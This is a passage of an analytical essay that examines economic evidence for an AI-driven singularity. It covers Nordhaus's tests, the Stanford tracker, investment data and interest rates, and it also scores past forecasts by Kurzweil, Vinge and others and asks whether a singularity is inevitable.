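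Earlier versions of the paper had slightly different tests. These included faster wage growth, according to a summary in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*. The 2017 draft still gives the wage figures in an appendix. Real wages in the United States grew by 2 per cent a year in the 1990s and by 1.1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2013. This slowdown is the opposite of what happens in the simulation.

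Nordhaus projected his two dates from slow trends, and he describes extrapolating capital's share as a "primitive exercise". The dates do not refute a forecast of a singularity within twenty years, because anyone who makes that forecast already expects these trends to accelerate. The failed tests are stronger evidence against it, since they show that by about 2014 the economy was not behaving like the early part of his simulation.

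### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus hoped that economists would use his tests to keep "a running scoreboard". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now does this with its Transformation Tracker, which it describes in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) and updates monthly. The tracker follows twelve American data series for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. The lab kept only three of Nordhaus's six tests.

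| Nordhaus's test | Nordhaus's result (2017 draft) | Tracker on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to get |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share | Positive, threshold around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Rising capital relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the direction is unclear |
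| Rising share of information capital | Positive, threshold over 100 years away | One series strong, two mild |
| Unmeasured productivity growth | Negative | Dropped, because no one publishes regular estimates |

The lab had a good reason to drop the ratio of capital to output, because it could either rise or fall. Companies may build a lot of capital before it can replace much labour, which would raise the ratio. But once machines drive growth, each unit of capital should produce more and more, which would lower it. Nordhaus's equation for the final stage also implies a falling ratio, unless statisticians count a better computer as more capital.

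The lab also added seven series. Growth in output, labour productivity and total energy use was neutral in July, while electricity generation and real interest rates gave mild evidence. The last two series measure the share of spending on a product that ends up with owners of capital, counting payments throughout the supply chain. If this share reached 100 per cent in some industry, machines could make more machines without human labour. The lab tracks the share for electronics and the highest share in any industry, and neither is rising.

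Of the twelve series, two gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence". Its research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports two strong, three mild and seven neutral for May; the real interest rate later moved from neutral to mild. Phil Trammell, who works on the tracker, wrote in an earlier version that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data".

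To rate each series, the lab's researchers fit a straight trend to its data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for good and bad years tending to cluster. They then simulate thousands of values the series might have taken after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. They count the latest one-year average as mild evidence if it is higher than 80 per cent of the simulated values, strong evidence if it is higher than 95 per cent, and contradictory evidence if it is in the lowest 20 per cent.

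If all twelve series had fluctuated around their 2010 levels, we would expect two or three to reach the top two categories by chance. Six did, so the economy has probably changed since 2010. But a series can also get a strong rating by continuing an old trend. The lab describes both strong series, capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical upward trends. It chose the 2010 level because it considers the persistence of such a trend to be evidence. That choice is reasonable for someone watching for a slow transformation. To find out whether AI has caused an acceleration, researchers would have to compare each series with its old trend extended to 2026, and the two series might no longer be rated strong.

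Most of the series with mild or strong ratings measure what companies own and how much electricity power stations generate. They show that companies are building the equipment that AI needs. The series for output and productivity, which would show whether that equipment is making the economy grow faster, are still neutral.

### Productivity and investment in the AI boom

Some economists think AI has already raised productivity. One of them is Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab and co-founded an AI consulting firm. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he put American productivity growth at about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average. He explains the timing with a "J-curve", in which companies first spend time and money reorganising their work around a new technology. This holds down measured productivity, and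 the gains come later.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent rise probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. One good year is weak evidence in any case, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and the tracker shows no break in that growth.

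Limited use explains part of the small effect. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI was used in only 5.7 per cent of working hours by mid-2025. If it made people 25 per cent more productive in those hours, the economy's output per hour would be only about 1.4 per cent higher. AI systems became much more capable in 2026, but their new capabilities don't affect national output until people use them.

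Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American economic growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.4 of the 2.2 percentage points. Building data centres raises output before anyone uses them, so this growth would have happened even if they turned out to be useless.

Wachter and Wachter use the same boom to infer what companies expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They argue that companies would invest this much only if they expected AI to become productive enough to repay the investment.

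Their calculation starts from the equipment the five companies had before the boom. If a quarter of it wears out every year and the $155 billion in 2022 just replaced what wore out, it was worth $620 billion. In the model, the best amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so if productivity multiplies by x, companies want x times as much equipment. They have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to x times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, so

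2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x)

which gives x = 2.7. Companies are therefore investing as if productivity in the AI sector had multiplied by about 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. The gains below are what AI adds to gross domestic product by 2030.

| Further jumps | Name of scenario | Probability | Gain in output | AI's share of output |
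|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | Transformative | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | Singularity | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the last scenario falls far short of Nordhaus's threshold. Wachter and Wachter give its average gain as 8.3 per cent a year by dividing the total gain of 58 per cent by seven, but the compound rate is about 6.8 per cent. The scenario's 25 per cent probability follows from a 50 per cent chance for each jump. They chose that figure to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not derive it from investment data, so the 25 per cent is not evidence for the scenario.

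The factor of 2.7 comes from investment data, but it measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win a market that only one or two of them can dominate. Even so, they are investing far more than one would expect if AI were to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7 per cent over ten years, a cautious estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that Wachter and Wachter cite.

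### What interest rates can show

Interest rates might be an earlier sign of explosive growth than productivity, because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Companies that expect high returns from new machines will also pay more to borrow. So if investors expected explosive growth soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. The Stanford lab calls current rates elevated but "not decisively outside" their historical range.

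But interest rates can rise only slightly even when investors expect a lot from AI. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the possibility of further AI booms would raise the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point if people moderately dislike risk. These people expect to be richer on average, but they also know the boom may never come, which makes safe savings more attractive and keeps the rate down. In an economy dominated by AI, the rise would be nearly 2 points for people who mind risk much less, and under 0.1 points for people who mind it much more.

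Economists disagree about whether rapid AI-driven growth would raise or lower interest rates. Nordhaus wrote in his draft that real rates would fall to zero as intelligent machines became abundant, although in his equations each unit of capital becomes more productive as growth accelerates. Interest rates also respond to government borrowing and central banks. A sudden rise of several percentage points with no other explanation would be worth taking seriously, but a rate close to normal is consistent with a wide range of beliefs about AI.

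### Whether the data would give a warning

All of these tests could miss a singularity that begins suddenly. If progress depends on people until AI can do the last few research tasks, it may speed up sharply only then. Before that point, economic data would look much the same whether or not one was coming. In Nordhaus's example of such a threshold, going from two pilots in an aeroplane to one doubles the work done per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

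The feedback could also start in an industry too small to affect national figures. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI sector made up about 3 per cent of output before the boom. If a sector of that size grows by 30 per cent in a year, it adds less than 1 percentage point to national growth. A few companies could automate their own research completely while output in the rest of the economy grew as usual.

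The elasticity of substitution might change as well. Nordhaus estimated it from data up to 2015, when computers could not do most human jobs. At an elasticity of 1.25, raising capital's share of income from 40 to 80 per cent takes about 7,800 times as much effective capital per worker. At an elasticity of 5, it takes only about nine times as much. If AI learned to do nearly every job, the elasticity could rise from 1.25 to 5 within a few years, and no one could predict this from twentieth-century estimates.

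Defenders of the tests can reply that replacing labour across an economy takes time even when the technology exists. Companies have to buy chips, connect them to power stations and reorganise their work, and these steps affect investment, electricity use and capital's share of income. In the example with an elasticity of 5, if effective capital per worker doubled every year, capital's share would take more than three years to rise from 40 to 80 per cent. The tracker's monthly updates would probably show a large rise before growth reached 20 per cent a year.

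Some jobs are also easier to automate than others, so detailed data should show changes before national totals do. The Stanford lab's Canaries Dashboard tracks employment using payroll records from 25,000 American companies. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 per cent a year in the least exposed. The gap is much smaller among workers of all ages, whose employment has grown by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2 per cent in the least exposed.

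The decline is larger in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI than in those where they work with it, as expected if AI is replacing labour. But the cause is still disputed. The lab's note cites research that attributes the fall in junior hiring to the spread of remote work, and a Danish study in which changes at individual companies were unrelated to whether they encouraged AI use. If AI is the cause, the decline is the kind of early sign that the defenders expect. It is still too small to affect the twelve national series much, since workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 per cent of employment in the sample.

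The reply therefore works well against forecasts of a singularity that spreads through the economy as companies automate one job after another, because that should leave signs in economic data years ahead. It works poorly against forecasts of an intelligence explosion inside AI companies, which may not leave such signs and is better looked for in measurements of AI research itself.

The neutral readings for output and productivity rule out an economic singularity in Nordhaus's sense by mid-2026, so Altman's announcement in July could have been right only in some other sense of the word. Machines had probably not replaced labour across most of the economy by then either, since capital's share was still rising at its old pace.

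Nordhaus's tests are weaker evidence about the future. In a forum discussion of his paper, one participant accepted that the tests count against a singularity soon and, on economic arguments alone, would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 per cent. The participant still gave an early singularity a meaningful probability, and noted that the tests use a small amount of fairly recent data. How far the absence of early signs should lower a forecast depends on how likely a singularity would be to produce them. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance to a singularity by 2040, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a singularity would already have produced clear signs in the national figures. If a world without a singularity would certainly show no such signs, their absence lowers the estimate to about 18 per cent. The estimate stays at 30 per cent for someone who expects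 a sudden explosion without earlier signs.

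## How past forecasts have turned out

Some singularity forecasts are now old enough to check, and a forecaster's past results are a reason to trust or doubt their next one. Scoring forecasts fairly takes care, because people who already know the outcome can interpret a forecast to suit themselves.

### How to score a forecast

Anyone scoring a forecast should settle what it means and when it falls due before looking at the outcome. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marks this as correct because people carried computers in their shirt pockets and wore music players on their sleeves, but many readers would have expected computers built into the clothing itself. He also allows himself a few years' delay because the book made its predictions by decade rather than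 by year, which is generous for a forecast made only ten years ahead.

It also helps to score a technology separately from its effect on society. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching and most business meetings would take place remotely. The software existed by then, but people preferred to meet in person. The pandemic made both predictions true in 2020. A single mark of "false" for 2019 hides that Kurzweil was right about the technology and wrong about what people would do with it.

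Vague forecasts need to be counted separately, because otherwise forecasters benefit from being vague. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest extracting a falsifiable statement from each forecast. Their example is Schmidhuber's "Omega point" in 2040, which can't be scored until someone works out what would count as an Omega point.

Some forecasts are also much easier than others. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, but also that most local roads would still be ordinary. The second prediction was correct, but anyone who expected no change would have got it right. A forecaster adds information only by being more accurate than a simple rule, such as "things will stay as they are" or "the trend will continue at its recent rate".

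If the forecaster gives a probability, scorers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Someone who gives 90 per cent to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81.

### The dates that Adams and Vinge gave

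Adams expected thought to reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Physicists developed quantum mechanics over the next few years, so thought had evidently not reached its limit. But the forecast was vague despite its exact date, because Adams never said what people would observe at the limit.

His law of acceleration is easier to check. If the power the world drew from coal had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown 1,024-fold between 1900 and 2000. But the world's use of energy from all sources grew only about tenfold.

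Fisher and Severini give Adams's date as "by or before the year 2025" because he also calculated what would happen if one of his phases lasted a century longer. Adams deserves little credit for the AI boom happening around 2025. He was writing about human thought, and he named two dates a century apart, which made it more likely that something remarkable would happen near one of them.

Vinge's 1993 essay contains two forecasts. In the abstract, Vinge predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody had built such an intelligence by then, although a defender could argue that large enough data centres already provided the means. In the main text, Vinge writes that he would be surprised if such an intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. It was not created before 2005, and the 2030 limit is still four years away. Because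 "surprised" is not a probability, this forecast can't be given a Brier score.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates but described the event more strictly. In 1993 he had written of "greater than human intelligence". In 2010 he wrote of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". As of 2026, AI systems can prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for over a century but can't design a test that METR's staff consider useful. Such systems arguably partly meet the 1993 description, but they clearly don't meet the 2010 one.

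Vinge had also expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming, and it didn't. In 2010 he noted that the fastest computers had passed a thousand trillion calculations a second, in line with a projection by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The continued progress counts slightly in Vinge's favour, though anyone who extended the trend would have expected it too. He had also expected "true technological unemployment" as the singularity approached, but national employment data show no large effect so far.

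### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than most futurists. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls scoring them "a difficult and contentious exercise", and the results vary widely. In his first review, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in one of his books and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In his second, he divided the same book into 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

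In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, though not everyone graded every statement. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, graded more harshly. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 on the same scale, making 3,078 assessments.

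| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first review | 2009 | 108 | 94% | not comparable |
| Kurzweil, second review | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers answered "cannot decide" in the remaining 10 to 13 per cent of their assessments. In his second review, Kurzweil called the remaining 12 per cent of his predictions partially correct.

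Kurzweil's generous readings of his own predictions explain part of the gap. He counted the prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as correct because the US Army and a few companies had them and he had never said they would be common. That is a fair reading of the words, but his reading of "embedded" is much less fair. The volunteers may have erred in the other direction, because people tend to mark a prediction false when they misunderstand it or haven't heard of a new product that fulfills it. Even so, two separate groups put his accuracy for 2009 at less than half of what he claimed.

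Armstrong calls Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator", because even 30 per cent accuracy is much better than chance for such specific statements. But chance is a very low standard, and readers of the results pointed out that any ordinary adult would beat it. They also noted that nobody had asked other people in 1999 to forecast the same things. One reader suggested that next time non-experts should mark in advance the predictions they agree with, so that a scorer can see how much Kurzweil improves on them.

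The pattern of hits and misses is more informative than the totals. On the 2019 list, the volunteers unanimously marked five statements false, all about virtual reality, touch at a distance or three-dimensional phone calls. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which required no knowledge of technology. The next, which was harder to foresee, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. A reader who reviewed the 2019 predictions thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Translation apps and accurate speech recognition had arrived, but computers still ran on silicon chips rather than the carbon nanotubes he had expected.

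One of Kurzweil's clearest misses was also in biology. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy had been rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the rise did not speed up. Such misses are hard to count against his law because he limits it to information technologies, as he did in his dispute with Modis. In 2010 he joked that men's shavers were not yet an information technology. Unless he says in advance which technologies have become information technologies, he can exclude any that fail to accelerate.

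Some readers think Kurzweil is right about what will happen but that his dates are too early. If he is ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true by 2039. Both versions can be tested, but in either case his original dates would be unreliable.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029, seems to be an exception. If AI had taken twice as long as he expected in 2005, a computer would not pass the Turing test until about 2053. By late 2026 AI could finish tasks that take a person a week and had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so progress is much closer to his schedule than that. The forecast is still open. Armstrong and Sotala cite "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" as a prediction that anyone can check, though the judges would still have to agree on how long to talk to the computer. Kurzweil's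 more recent version, an AI that can do everything any human can, is far more demanding. It would fail if there were a single ordinary job that no AI could do, even if a chatbot had passed the Turing test by fooling every judge.

### Whether people predict rescue in their own lifetimes

Critics sometimes attribute predicted singularity dates to the forecasters' fear of death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that several of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she compared the dates when they expected this to be possible with the years they would turn seventy. According to a fellow researcher, the dates matched for each colleague, but Maes did not keep the data.

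In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly turned the idea into a "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Under this law, most favourable predictions about future technology are for dates within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly collected singularity predictions and found that about half met this condition, assuming the forecasters lived to 100.

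Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version, in which people place the event close to their own deaths. From a database of 257 predictions about AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these. Only 12 of those 55 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a later version of the data and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how many years away they thought AI was. If people expected AI just before they died, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older people would expect it sooner.

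These results count against Maes's pattern for AI forecasts in general. Kelly's version is much easier to satisfy and shows less about motives. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits it even if they don't fear death. AI Impacts adds that the pattern might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, which, unlike human-level AI, could directly save a person's life. Nobody has a good dataset to test this. A forecaster's hopes are a reason to check the argument more carefully, but the argument may still be sound.

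Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which many predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. This was true of 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar distribution. One possible explanation is that a date twenty years away is near enough to attract interest but far enough to spare the forecaster embarrassment. The experts' predictions also often differed by fifty years or more, so most of them had to be badly wrong.

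### How errors grow with distance

Forecasts of a single technology's cost have a much better record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simplest method, which is to assume that the cost will keep changing at its recent average rate. For each of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, they picked a past year, used costs from the previous few years to forecast later ones, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible year produced 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

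They also derived a formula for how large the errors should be. Let m be the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster uses, and τ the number of years ahead. The average squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale and in units of the technology's usual year-to-year variation, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from unpredictable good and bad years, whose effects add up over time. The second, τ²/m, arises because the forecaster has only m years of data to estimate the trend, and a small error in the annual rate has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. In long-range forecasts the second term dominates, so the typical logarithmic error grows in proportion to the number of years ahead.

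The cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year in the data that Farmer and Lafond used. The table applies their formula to transistor costs, assuming 20 years of past changes. An error of "2 times" means that the true cost is typically double or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error | Error expressed as time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 6 months |
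| 5 | 12 times | 1.9 times | 15 months |
| 10 | 148 times | 2.7 times | 2 years |
| 20 | 22,000 times | 5.0 times | 3.2 years |

An error of a factor of five is large for a budget, but here it shifts the date of reaching a given cost by only about three years. With 5 years of past changes instead of 20, the typical error at twenty years would be a factor of about 30, or nearly seven years. Actual errors are somewhat larger than the table shows because years of rapid improvement tend to follow one another.

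These results support Kurzweil's claim that the cost of computing is predictable, but they give much less support to his wider law. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, so their success rate applies to technologies already known to be getting cheaper. They dropped nuclear electricity, for example, whose cost had risen two- or threefold. The price of coal had no long-term trend over 150 years, while solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. No one in the late 1950s could have used a general law of progress to predict which of these energy sources would improve.

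The main alternative to extending the trend is Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law performs only slightly better than the simple trend, and that the two methods usually err in the same direction. Getting the same answer from both is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

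Experts can do worse than either. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. They still recommend using expert judgement alongside the statistics, because a trend line can't show that a technology is about to change direction.

### The record of sceptics and cautious experts

Some sceptics' forecasts have failed badly, such as Modis's ceiling for internet use, which was far too low. The largest recent set of errors concerns AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from the previous two years with what happened. The forecasters include AI researchers, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting world events.

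| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
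| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

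Armstrong and Sotala explained in 2012 why such dates are hard to predict. People are fairly good at estimating how long work will take when it mainly requires effort and money, but poor at estimating when somebody will have a new idea. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought a proof was probably not close because the problem had been open for so long, but it was proved fourteen years later.

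Todd's numbers do not show that AI sceptics were wrong about everything. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on national output and employment by now, and they were right. Nordhaus judged that an economic singularity was not near, and that has also held so far. Kurzweil's record is also split, since he was more accurate about what computers could do than about how people would live with them. The misses about AI are also not independent. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts of test scores, task lengths and revenue will all be too low, so the four misses may reflect a single surprise.

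Simply extending the right trend would have beaten most of these experts' forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a value halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued. He also misread test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent doubles a model's success rate, so a similar improvement from 10 per cent would take it to 20, not 12. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasters of human-level AI rarely get this kind of feedback, because their dates are usually decades away.

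The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress that many readers considered extreme, has also been fairly accurate, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it described.

Several researchers have changed their minds in public. Cotra titled a 2026 post "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", and Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Such admissions are good evidence that progress was faster than these people expected, but weaker evidence about 2027, because someone who has just been too cautious can easily overcorrect. The forecast that superintelligent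 AI "might arrive as soon as" 2027 also can't be proven wrong, since it would be just as true if nothing happened that year.

### Forecasts that are still open

Two leaders of Google DeepMind have made forecasts that people can check soon. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported his co-founder's estimate. Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, while Hassabis uses "AGI" for one with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

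| Forecaster | Event | Last date | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI, 65% likely | End of 2027 | Ordinary mental tasks remain that most people can do and no AI can |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2029 | AI still lacks an ability such as choosing worthwhile research questions |
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Expert judges can still tell it from a person in a long conversation |
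| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | End of 2030 | People still outperform every AI at important intellectual work |
| Kurzweil | Singularity, with people merged with machines | End of 2045 | Human intelligence has not multiplied through such a merger |

The last column is one reasonable reading of each forecast. The forecasters might object to it, but their objections would count only if they made them now. Hassabis has proposed a stricter test, which is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. That test can't be run unless somebody builds such an AI.

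If Legg's forecast misses, that would not show that 65 per cent was a bad estimate, because events with that probability fail to happen about a third of the time. His Brier score would be 0.42 for a miss and 0.12 for a hit. We would need dozens of his forecasts to find out whether his probabilities are reliable. Both men also have a commercial interest in AI, which is a reason for caution. But their forecasts can be checked soon, unlike those that placed AI twenty years away.

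### What a good record would prove

A forecaster's record is evidence about forecasts of the same kind. Someone who has predicted the cost of computing well for twenty years deserves trust when predicting its cost five years from now, but has not yet shown any skill at predicting unemployment or the end of the human era. Even a forecaster with a perfect record may be wrong next time, since someone who is right 86 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting twenty independent forecasts right in a row.

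Neither a good forecasting record nor a trend can show that an outcome is inevitable. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a forecaster's model would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. Armstrong tried this with Moore's law and concluded that the law depended mainly on a continuing market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

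## Whether a singularity is inevitable

People who call the singularity inevitable think nobody could stop it, even by trying. That doesn't follow from the earlier claims that the trends in computing and AI are real, will continue for as long as people pay for them, and lead to an intelligence explosion, even if all three are true.

The belief that societies have no choice about a singularity is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society follows. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you one with the industrial capitalist. Marx was describing what machines do to a society that has them. Anyone who calls a singularity inevitable must also believe that no society can decide against having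 the machines.

### How competition could force a technology on everyone

Vinge called the singularity "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible. He expected competition to defeat milder restraints too, such as building rules into a superhuman machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, so people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous machine.

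Some political scientists explain technological determinism through selection. A new technology makes the countries and companies that adopt it richer or better armed. Those that refuse it lose wars, customers or investors until they give in or disappear. Everyone may choose freely, yet an observer could still predict which technologies will survive. On this account, choices matter a great deal within one company or decade, but competition matters more than choices do across continents and centuries.

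In the nineteenth century, Japan and China both faced Western powers with steamships and modern guns, but they responded differently to the same pressure. Japan's Meiji government modernised its state, while Qing China failed to. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) connects this difference with what each country's elite believed. China's slower modernisation did not keep modern weapons out of the region, because Japan had them first and defeated China in the war of 1894–95.

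Competitive pressure also changes over time. *Technological Change and the International System* draws on more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries adopted twenty technologies over the past two centuries and finds that adoption sped up and slowed down in waves. If rivalry between states is sometimes weak, competition can't guarantee the same result in every period.

A single developer, however, might be enough to cause a singularity. Suppose five developers could each start an intelligence explosion, and each has a 90 per cent chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With twenty developers it is 12 per cent. An agreement changes this calculation because the decisions are no longer independent. While it holds, all the developers hold back. Vinge's argument is therefore much stronger against a country or company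 that abstains alone than against an agreement among everyone able to go ahead.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) offers a reason to expect superintelligence even without a race, which he calls the "Technological Completion Conjecture". It holds that if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A possible technology is one consistent with the laws of physics and the available materials.

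The reasoning is that progress in one field makes work in others easier. Funders may neglect a technology for decades, but instruments and knowledge improve in the meantime, until "even a tiny effort" would be enough to develop it. If an AI system cost $1 billion to build today, and general progress in chips and software cut that cost tenfold every two years, it would cost $10,000 after ten years. A ban would then have to restrain millions of people instead of a few large companies.

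Bostrom also points out that distant events are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. We may not know where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, yet be confident that she will have arrived after five hours. Similarly, someone could be unsure when superintelligence will come and still be confident that it will.

The conjecture applies only if development continues. Development could stop because of a catastrophe or because people everywhere gave it up, and Bostrom accepts that someone might believe the conjecture but expect development to stop. He also describes two ways the conjecture itself could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or people might continue other research but never develop a technology that they could have developed.

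A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligent AI would be a case of that last kind, so using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail assumes the conclusion. Bostrom does give a reason to expect a ban to become harder to enforce, which is that other research keeps making the forbidden work cheaper. A government could slow this by also restricting research on chips, though at a much higher cost.

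The conjecture also concerns what people will be able to do, and Bostrom writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. The United States and the Soviet Union both gained the ability to destroy each other's cities, but neither did. An intelligence explosion would likewise require somebody to let machines design their successors and to keep supplying them with chips and electricity.

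The conjecture also doesn't include a date, so it gives no support to a particular one such as 2045. Bostrom notes that someone could accept his view of technology and still deny that past growth had to happen as it did. They might hold, he writes, that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution would come at a quite different time, or would never come, leaving only a slow trickle of inventions.

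### The choices behind Moore's law

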